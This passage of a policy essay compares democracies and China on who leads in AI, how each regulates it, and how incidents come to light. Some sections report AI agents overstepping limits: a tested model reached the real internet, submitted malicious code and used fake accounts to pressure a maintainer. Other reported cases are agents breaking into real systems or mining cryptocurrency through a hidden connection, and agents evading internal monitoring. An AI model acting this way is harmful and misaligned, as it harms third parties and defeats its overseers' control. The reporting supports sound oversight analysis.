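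Since then both countries have mainly bought foreign technology. G42 is building a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI as a leading customer and Nvidia supplying the chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025, which also relies on American chips. Both companies needed Washington's permission, and in November 2025 it allowed each of them to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. An autocrat can decide quickly to spend billions on AI, but these countries have small populations and few researchers of their own. Their experience shows that money and central control aren't enough to reach the frontier. Russia, a larger autocracy with a strong tradition in mathematics, also trails far behind, though sanctions and the departure of many engineers since 2022 would have hurt it under any government.

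Most democracies also trail the United States. France's Mistral is the strongest independent developer in Europe. Epoch AI scored Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, at 134.9, below the 139.3 it gave DeepSeek-R1, released four months earlier. In 2024, the German company Aleph Alpha gave up trying to compete with the largest models. Researchers in Toronto and Montreal did much of the early work on deep learning, but American companies hired many of them and turned the ideas into products. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, so part of what counts as American AI is British.

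China has overtaken nearly every liberal democracy in building language models, so liberal institutions clearly don't guarantee a place at the frontier. This is a serious problem for the claim that liberal democracies do better on average at the frontier, at least if one simply counts countries. But China has 1.4 billion people, and a fair test would compare countries of similar size and wealth. Nearly all other autocracies are also far behind, including those richer per person than China.

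America's lead seems to come from an unusual combination of a large rich market, plentiful capital, foreign talent and access to chips. Size alone doesn't explain it. The European Union has about 450 million people, an economy roughly as large as China's at market exchange rates, excellent universities and independent courts, but its capital and customers are still divided among 27 countries. India is a democracy with more people than China, but it is much poorer. Free institutions probably helped create America's combination of advantages over many decades, but they haven't produced it anywhere else.

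## The argument that democracies should lead in AI, and China's answer

Since 2021 American officials and technology executives have developed an argument that democracies ought to lead in AI. Most of them stood to gain money or influence if people accepted it. The argument is separate from any evidence that America is ahead, because an American lead doesn't show that America, or any other democracy, ought to lead.

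### From proving democracy works to American dominance

*A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report of March 2021, warned that the United States couldn't counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals without the help of like-minded countries. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who was also investing in AI companies, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission asked Congress to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and companies like these could expect to sell some of the computing for that research.

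That same month President Biden described a "battle between the utility of democracies in the 21st century and autocracies". "We've got to prove democracy works," he said, as ThePrint reported. He was about to ask Congress for some $2 trillion for infrastructure and research. In December, in his *Remarks by President Biden at the Summit for Democracy Closing Session* (2021), he promised to work with countries that shared democratic values on rules for emerging technologies. Biden's version is risky for a liberal because it makes the case for democracy depend on results, so the case fails if China grows faster or builds better AI.

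Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more concerned with war. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that the first country with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could dominate all the others. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He also argued that a dictator with superintelligence could replace his police and soldiers with machines that never disobey, and no longer have to fear coups or revolts. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

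In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI's future would be either democratic or authoritarian, with "no third option", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). Altman called for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and international bodies to set norms. OpenAI itself needed the data centres and power plants. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Altman also implied that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. He made the frontier claim too, attributing the American lead to a political system that lets companies and researchers innovate.

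Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, proposed a more detailed plan that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition, until its adversaries found they were better off not competing. He called this an "entente strategy" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which Fukuyama's hopes for liberal democracy come true. But he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself.

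In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added conditions for membership in the coalition. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect their own citizens against it. Countries with less in common could join if they met the same standards.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) supports tighter chip controls, action against distillation and the promotion of American AI exports, with the aim of a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would profit from all three measures, because they would help it against Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything Anthropic has done. In early 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company wouldn't let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans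 or for fully autonomous weapons.

The Trump administration emphasizes America more than democracy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The think tank CNAS (2025) describes a shift from restricting chip exports towards promoting American technology abroad. The plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, according to ABS-CBN's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*. Meta's head of global affairs praised the plan for creating the right rules "for companies like ours", quoted in TRT World's *What's Trump's AI action plan*.

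### The argument in four premises

These authors differ in emphasis, but the argument for a democratic lead needs four premises:

1. The leader in AI will gain decisive power over everyone else.
2. Power like that is safer when somebody can check it.
3. Democracies check their governments, and autocracies don't.
4. Democracies can take the lead and keep it.

Only the fourth depends on the growth and frontier claims. If China became richer than America tomorrow, that wouldn't change what superintelligence can do in a war or whether a Chinese court can overrule the Party.

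China's success makes the fourth premise less certain, because a country that stays a few months behind with far fewer chips might eventually move ahead. But it also makes the argument more urgent. If autocracies couldn't lead in new technology, democracies would have little reason to hold them back. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, so his case for export controls assumes that the strongest version of the frontier claim is false.

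The first premise is a forecast. For a two-year lead in AI to produce a 25-year lead in military technology, like the one in the Gulf War, weapons would have to improve more than 12 times as fast as usual. With a lead of six months, closer to what America has now, they would have to improve 50 times as fast, and armies would also need time to build and test them. Aschenbrenner argues that a few months might be enough if the first superintelligence could disable an enemy's forces by hacking. Both he and Amodei also doubt that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, since AI might find the submarines that carry them. Nobody can rule out these possibilities, but the smaller the lead and the faster rivals can copy the technology, the less power the leader is likely to gain.

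The second premise is easier to defend. Aschenbrenner wants free societies to lead because he doesn't know which values are right, and he trusts systems in which people can notice and correct mistakes. His argument doesn't assume that Chinese leaders are unusually cruel. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively predicts that China might become less repressive if it controlled the future, but expects that one or a few leaders would still hold immense power. Even if those leaders were kind, nobody could be sure that their successors would be.

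The third premise is mostly true of how governments treat their own citizens, but less clearly true of how they treat foreigners. American voters can punish a president who uses AI against Americans, but Iraqis had no vote on the 2003 invasion. Democracies rarely fight one another, yet they have often attacked autocracies. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, although it threatens to take Taiwan by force. Amodei himself thinks the people most likely to suffer from the Party's use of AI are Chinese. That is a good reason to oppose the repression, but the claim that China would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries needs a separate argument.

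### When trying to win makes everyone less safe

Even if all four premises are true, trying to lead could do more harm than it prevents. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. He thinks companies are closer to building AI that outperforms people than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race might lose control of what it built. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, argues that treating the contest as zero-sum also raises the risk of conflict between America and China, possibly over Taiwan.

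Supporters of a democratic lead agree that a close race is dangerous. Aschenbrenner says that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, while one two months ahead could not. Anthropic also warns that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions. Both conclude that democracies need a bigger lead. But America's current lead is a few months, well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. A country that tries to widen its lead and fails ends up in a close race, with the safety risks that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic describe.

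A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that without a race there is a 5% chance of a disastrous accident and a 50% chance that an autocracy ends up leading. Racing raises the chance of an accident to 10% but cuts the chance of an autocratic lead to 20%. If a leading autocracy would cause an equally bad disaster with probability q, and a leading democracy never would, the total risks are:

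without a race: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × q

with a race: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 × q

Racing is safer only if q is above about 17%. The numbers are invented, and a different guess about accidents would change that threshold. But if democracies might misuse their lead too, the case for racing depends roughly on how much more dangerous an autocracy would be, so it gets weaker as democracies lose their checks on power.

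### Are democracies still checking their governments?

The United States is the only democracy with a clear lead over China, so the argument depends heavily on American institutions. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues estimate that Congress's power to constrain the president, one of the checks that matter most here, fell by about a third that year. America still scores much closer to Taiwan than to China, so the third premise hasn't failed. But each president inherits the surveillance systems and weapons that earlier ones built, so the premise has to hold for every president.

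Amodei accepts much of this objection. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He notes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, and that AI weakens those safeguards further because a government needs fewer people to carry out its orders. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He wants new laws to enforce this limit, since a government could otherwise record every conversation in a public street and use AI to work out who is loyal.

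Democracies and autocracies already share some authoritarian practices. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American licence-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and the platform that Chinese police use to pick out suspects in Xinjiang. It finds similar problems in both kinds of regime. Police gained access to data that other agencies had collected, regulation had gaps, and the people who were supposed to supervise the software often didn't.

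The comparison shows that elections don't prevent such abuses. It can't show that the abuses are equally common or severe everywhere, because Sania and colleagues chose one system per country and deliberately didn't compare the systems' scale or impact. Amsterdam dropped the Dutch system, which was meant to detect welfare fraud, after a trial found that it was biased, but Uyghurs had no comparable way to stop the platform in Xinjiang. The Israeli system, Lavender, helped the army identify suspected militants in Gaza, whose residents can't vote in Israeli elections.

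### Partners in the Gulf

America's alliances don't fit the argument well either. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates score barely above China on V-Dem's index, yet America lets both buy advanced chips that it denies to Chinese companies. OpenAI agreed to become a leading customer of the Abu Dhabi data centre campus less than a year after Altman's call for democratic AI. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, although he thought this would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company that September.

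A defender can reply that democracies have allied with worse governments, including Stalin's, to defeat a greater danger. The Gulf states don't build frontier models, and Washington can cut off their supply of new chips. But Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centres as a separate risk, because their rulers could seize the machines and run the AI themselves. The policy may still be sensible if partners only need to be friendly to America, but it no longer keeps AI under democratic control.

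### China's answer

China's government rejects the idea that a country's political system should determine its place in AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups based on ideology, a clear reference to coalitions of democracies, and says nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. It also calls for a greater voice for developing countries.

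China followed with a more practical document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in July 2025, three days after the American action plan. Its 13 points cover data centres, shared data, technical standards, safety and training for poorer countries, and give the United Nations a central role. It describes AI as a potential "international public good". A new World AI Cooperation Organization began work in July 2026 with 29 founding countries, according to *From technology challenger to rule maker* (2026), an opinion article in the state magazine Beijing Review. The next day Xi said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country, as quoted in China Daily's *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026).

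These proposals rest on a view of human rights that puts subsistence and development first. This view resembles Lee Kuan Yew's advice to put order before liberty. Sen's reply that political freedom is part of development applies here too. China's leaders can also point to their own record. In 2017 Xi told a Party congress that China offered a new option to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent.

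An article for the Wilson Center, an American research institute, questions whether others can take that option, because no country has successfully copied China's path. The article's main test case is Ethiopia, whose leaders had looked to China since at least 2005. Ethiopia's annual growth fell from 13.6% in 2004 to around 5% in 2021 and 2022. This is weak evidence on its own, because the country was dealing with a pandemic and a civil war, and 5% is respectable growth. In any case, a country can want Chinese AI without wanting to copy China's political system.

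### Open weights as diplomacy

China's most attractive offer is free models. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing hopes to gain influence through wide use of its AI, even if America has the most powerful model. In a 2024 plan, China promised to share models, expertise and infrastructure with developing countries. Osaji puts the price of running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, at about $1.71 per million tokens (pieces of words), against $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By one industry estimate, up to 80% of developers who use open-weight tools build on Chinese models.

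Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. Model weights that anyone can download come close. A Kenyan university can adapt a Chinese model to Swahili and keep using it even if China and Kenya fall out, whereas an American company can cut off access to a model it runs on its own computers. Open weights therefore give poorer countries some independence. But these countries still need chips to run the model, and its developer can choose not to release the weights of the next one. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories seemed to be withholding the weights of their best models. Two months later Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, an important exception.

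China also benefits from sharing its models openly. Countries that build on them become more likely to buy Chinese cloud services and chips, and to support Chinese technical standards. The models may also carry Chinese censorship, although users with enough skill can retrain them to remove it. Criminals can benefit too, because anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Even the China Daily article acknowledges that open weights carry a risk of misuse.

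### Equal states and unequal citizens

The main weakness of China's position is that it focuses much more on the rights of states than on those of the people who live in them. Its documents call for AI that puts people first and respects their privacy, but they don't give a citizen any way to challenge her own government, and non-interference makes it harder for outsiders to help her. If her police buy Chinese cameras to find the organisers of a protest, non-interference shields the police from outside pressure. China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI, so it has a commercial as well as a political reason to favour non-interference.

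Equality among states also differs from equality among people. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. If every government had one vote on the rules for AI, governments that V-Dem considers not freely elected would hold just over half the votes.

But China's critics have a similar problem. Most of the world's people would have no say in a coalition of rich democracies, and the government of Nigeria or Indonesia, whatever its faults, probably represents its own people better than the US government does. China is right that a few countries shouldn't make the rules for everyone. That supports giving other countries a voice, but it doesn't show that power inside each country should go unchecked.

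### What other countries think

In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. People trusted the United States more than China, but they trusted the European Union most, although it has no company at the frontier of AI. Most of the countries surveyed were democracies, so the survey shows little about opinion outside democracies.

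A wider survey the same year, the Democracy Perception Index, however, found that people viewed China more favourably than the United States. An organisation founded to promote democracy commissions the index, which covered about 100 countries and asked about general opinions, not AI. Positive views of China exceeded negative ones by 14 percentage points. For the United States the balance was minus 5, down from plus 22 a year earlier. America's constitution hadn't changed, so a drop that large in one year suggests that people were reacting to what its government did.

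Governments mostly avoid choosing between America and China. At the United Nations in 2024, more than 120 countries sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and more than 140 sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build it. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have sponsored both, and America and China each backed the other's resolution. Washington has since gathered its own partners, and 35 countries have signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to AInauten's *Chinas günstige KI-Modelle setzen Washingtons Chip-Allianz unter Druck*.

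Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, told 80,000 Hours that he expects most countries without frontier models of their own, by default, to suffer the risks of AI and receive few of the benefits. He advises them to find a part of the supply chain that others need. Some already deal with both the United States and China, like the United Arab Emirates, which has American chips and a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

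## Whether either system controls advanced AI better

The argument for a democratic lead depends on power over AI being safer when somebody can check it. One of the best replies is Nathan Gardels's *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026). Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, thinks that open societies have so many competing voices that "there is no core institution or vested authority that can impose control". Scientists, the Pope and even company bosses warn about AI, but legislators are slow, people suspect the bosses of wanting to shut out competitors, and President Trump calls the fears a "hoax". The Chinese Communist Party has the authority to impose control, and Gardels expects it to act because a superintelligent machine could threaten its rule.

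He is right that the Chinese system can move companies quickly. In June 2025, while about 13 million students sat the college entrance exam, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot switched off photo recognition in their chatbots to prevent cheating. American companies probably wouldn't do that for the SAT. A government with this much influence could probably get its companies to pause a dangerous experiment too.

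But Gardels treats democratic governments' unwillingness to restrain AI developers as an inability to do so. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The American government stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, which cost the company billions of dollars. Congress and the president could restrain AI developers too if they wanted to, and voters can replace them.

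### What the Party is afraid of

Gardels's main evidence is the September article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six threats from AI. The first is a threat to political and ideological security from hostile forces that use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours. The others are cyberattacks, espionage, foreign restrictions on technology, the strain on law and social order, and war. None of the six headings is about people losing control of an AI system.

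Chen's statements also undermine the claim that the Party firmly controls AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his view that AI is outpacing existing laws, making it harder to regulate effectively. He wants a new platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. He also says that AI must be treated as a strategic industry, according to Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Besides losing power, the Party fears falling behind America, which gives it the same reason to take risks as American companies have.

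Control of speech could still help a government control dangerous capabilities, because a regulator that can block a chatbot over its political answers can also block one that gives out dangerous information about viruses. But dangerous capabilities are harder to test for. Anyone can check a chatbot's political answers by asking it about the Tiananmen protests. Finding out whether a model could help design a pathogen, or would break into computers when unmonitored, takes specialists and long experiments.

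Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, refused 86% of lawful political requests about China in Liu and colleagues' English-language experiment. Yet in September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets round refusals), compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, and Liu and colleagues didn't use jailbreaks, so the 86% and the 94% aren't directly comparable. Still, strict political censorship hadn't made DeepSeek's models hard to misuse.

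### China's rules

China mainly regulates AI services that reach the public. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The company describes what the algorithm does and submits its own security assessment. The 2023 measures on generative AI extended these duties to chatbots, which in practice need the regulator's approval before public release. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services.

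A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to test, starting with content that threatens state power or national unity and including discrimination and privacy. Each company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. It must write another 500 that the model should answer, some of them about Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. The standard sets no similar pass mark for help with biological weapons.

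Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, also from September 2025, is the Chinese document that deals most directly with extreme dangers. It discusses AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control. But the framework is guidance that companies don't have to follow. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could use a much more dangerous model internally without filing anything under them.

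Enforcement may also depend on local officials. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes provinces and cities competing for talent and investing in AI. Officials whose city has invested in a laboratory have little reason to report its mistakes to the central government.

### European and American rules

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on what a model can do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

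The threshold is crude. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at its release, with less than half that much computing. The Commission can add a smaller model to the list, but only after it notices the danger. The Act also exempts military AI, and research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The United States requires less of developers. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results for their largest models with the government. That December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect weeks later. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and it protects employees who report dangers. Unlike the Chinese measures,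 it covers models that a company uses only internally, by requiring developers to send summaries of the risks to the state.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Services open to the Chinese public | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Before release | Security assessment and registration | Developer assesses and reduces risks | Developer publishes a safety plan and a report |
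| Deadline for reporting incidents | 4 hours for larger network security incidents | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Heaviest penalty | Suspension of the service | Removal from the market, or a fine of 3% of turnover | Fine of $1 million per violation |

Of the three systems, only China's requires developers to get approval before release. It could be the strictest if regulators tested for dangerous capabilities as thoroughly as they test for political content. California's maximum fine is too small to deter a company the size of OpenAI.

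### What developers publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long safety reports with most major models, covering tests for hacking, deception and help with weapons. The companies choose most of the tests and can leave out embarrassing results.

Chinese developers usually publish less. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature*, an exception, rated the model's safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with DeepSeek's filters switched on. People who download the weights have to supply their own filters. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against the red lines and found that none had crossed one.

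In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight AI developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got a D or D−, but so did the American developers Meta and xAI, so being based in a democracy doesn't make a developer careful. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would do badly.

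### A test that reached the real internet

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing whether models could break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It had deliberately connected the test to the internet and switched off the models' usual safeguards. On the morning of 28 July its monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff began investigating within minutes.

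AISI (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI says the model also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI says nobody was harmed.

AISI published its first report a week later. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI had run the test 122 times on several models, and in ten of those runs models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

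In October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models.

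Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models being more aware that they were in a test. The second explanation would be worrying, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may behave badly in use. Outsiders can follow this disagreement because AISI, a government institute, and Anthropic, which made the model, both published their evidence.

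### Who else gets to look

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It might have discovered the fourth case anyway, but it had missed it for seven months, and it looked again because it was preparing to show its records to an outside evaluator.

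METR has found problems at OpenAI too. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring and found several ways for an AI agent to avoid it. When they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error and may pick up unwanted behavior. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

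That month Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November and can ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies decide how much the evaluators see.

The European Commission can investigate AI companies without being invited to. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and on 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers these tests, according to The Next Web, so the Commission may have less power than it appears to.

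A Chinese equivalent of METR would need the Party to tolerate its reports. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, writes that the authorities strictly control the media and universities and consistently refuse to allow independent organising. But Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so British and American testers can examine Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, though they can't see what happened during its training.

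### Why a count of incidents misleads

Nearly all the incidents described here involve American models. That doesn't show that Chinese models are safer, because the public hears only about incidents that someone notices and then discloses:

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share disclosed

Outsiders can't tell from disclosed incidents alone whether American or Chinese AI laboratories are safer, because laboratories may not notice or disclose every incident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American laboratories have 20 incidents in a year, notice half and disclose all of those, while Chinese laboratories have 40, notice a quarter and disclose a tenth of those. The public would hear of ten American incidents and one Chinese one, although China had twice as many. It could hear the same totals if China had fewer incidents than the United States.

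Some Chinese developers do disclose problems. In December 2025, a team linked to Alibaba reported that an AI agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall had detected the activity. But the public learned of it from a few paragraphs in a long technical paper on another subject.

China's government may learn of some incidents sooner than California's, because network operators in China must report larger ones within hours. The rules are designed to inform the state first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, software on millions of computers, and told the volunteers who maintained it, as security researchers normally do. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly reported the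 flaw to the ministry.

Democracies can discourage openness too. The two companies the Commission is questioning are the ones that disclosed their incidents. If regulators punish companies for what they disclose and leave silent ones alone, companies will stop disclosing incidents.

### Fast action and late news in the pandemic

COVID-19 tested nearly every government at once, and both sides of this argument can cite the results. Narita and Sudo also studied the pandemic, and they estimate that one standard deviation more democracy led to about 350 more COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020. They attribute this mainly to democracies' weaker and narrower restrictions at the start, rather than to delays in imposing them.

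The estimate is probably too large. China and the United States differ in democracy by three standard deviations, which would account for 1,050 deaths per million, about as many as America recorded that year. That would leave no deaths to attribute to America's other disadvantages. Taiwan, which is about as democratic as the United States, recorded seven deaths in 2020 among almost 24 million people. Narita and Sudo also warn that governments may have misreported deaths.

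On the morning of 31 December 2019, a Taiwanese health official saw the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang's warning to his colleagues on an online forum. Taiwan began inspecting flights from Wuhan that day, almost three weeks before Chinese officials confirmed that the infection was spreading between people. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2020) that China would have had 95% fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its controls three weeks earlier.

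Once Beijing acted, it was very effective. It sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January 2020. By the end of 2021, China had reported fewer than 5,000 Covid-19 deaths, while America had reported more than 800,000.

Then the Party was slow to change course. By 2022 there were good vaccines and a milder variant, but officials' careers depended on keeping COVID cases near zero. That November, only about 40% of Chinese people over 80 had received a booster. The government dropped most controls in December with little preparation. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. A 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, which relied partly on obituaries from three universities, estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

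That is about 1,300 deaths per million people, well under half the rate the United States recorded over the whole pandemic. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each recorded fewer than 1,000 per million, though official counts miss some deaths. So China probably did better than the United States and worse than these three nearby democracies.

American leaders hid the truth as well. In February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, while playing it down in public. Americans learned of this in September, before they voted in November.

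The first warnings about a dangerous AI system might come, as they did in the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, from a few people whose superiors didn't want to hear them. If there was still time to act after that, China's ability to shut everything down would be very useful.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Autocracies have more extreme outcomes than democracies, both good and bad. A country can recover from a bad economic decade, as China did after the Great Famine and the Cultural Revolution, but it might not be able to recover from losing control of an AI system more capable than any human.

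In the earlier growth example, the standard deviation was 2 percentage points for democracies and 4 for autocracies. On a bell curve, a result 8 points below average is four standard deviations down for a democracy, which happens about once in 30,000 draws, but two standard deviations down for an autocracy, which happens about once in 44. Doubling the spread makes this disaster about 700 times as likely. Real disasters don't follow a bell curve so neatly, and growth rates may be a poor guide to how governments handle AI, so the 700 is only illustrative. But if one bad result can't be undone, a good average does little to make up for it.

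Gardels could answer that in America, any of several companies could make the fatal mistake. If five companies each have a 2% chance of making it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. An authority that could stop all five would make people safer, as long as its own chance of a fatal mistake was lower than that.

The Party hasn't used its authority in this way. It has let dozens of developers compete and allowed Moonshot and others to publish the weights of very capable models. An American company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can switch the model off the same day, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. American companies have released weights too, though rarely for the best American models, so Chinese developers have been less cautious about this irreversible decision.

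### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have a reason to talk about AI, since a mistake in either country could harm the other. Fudan University traces their official AI dialogue to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

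U.S.-China talks on AI resumed under Trump. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed on a new dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first round had taken place by September, while Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI.

Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. They establish a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The wording doesn't define an incident or oblige either country to report one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a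 formal AI agreement.

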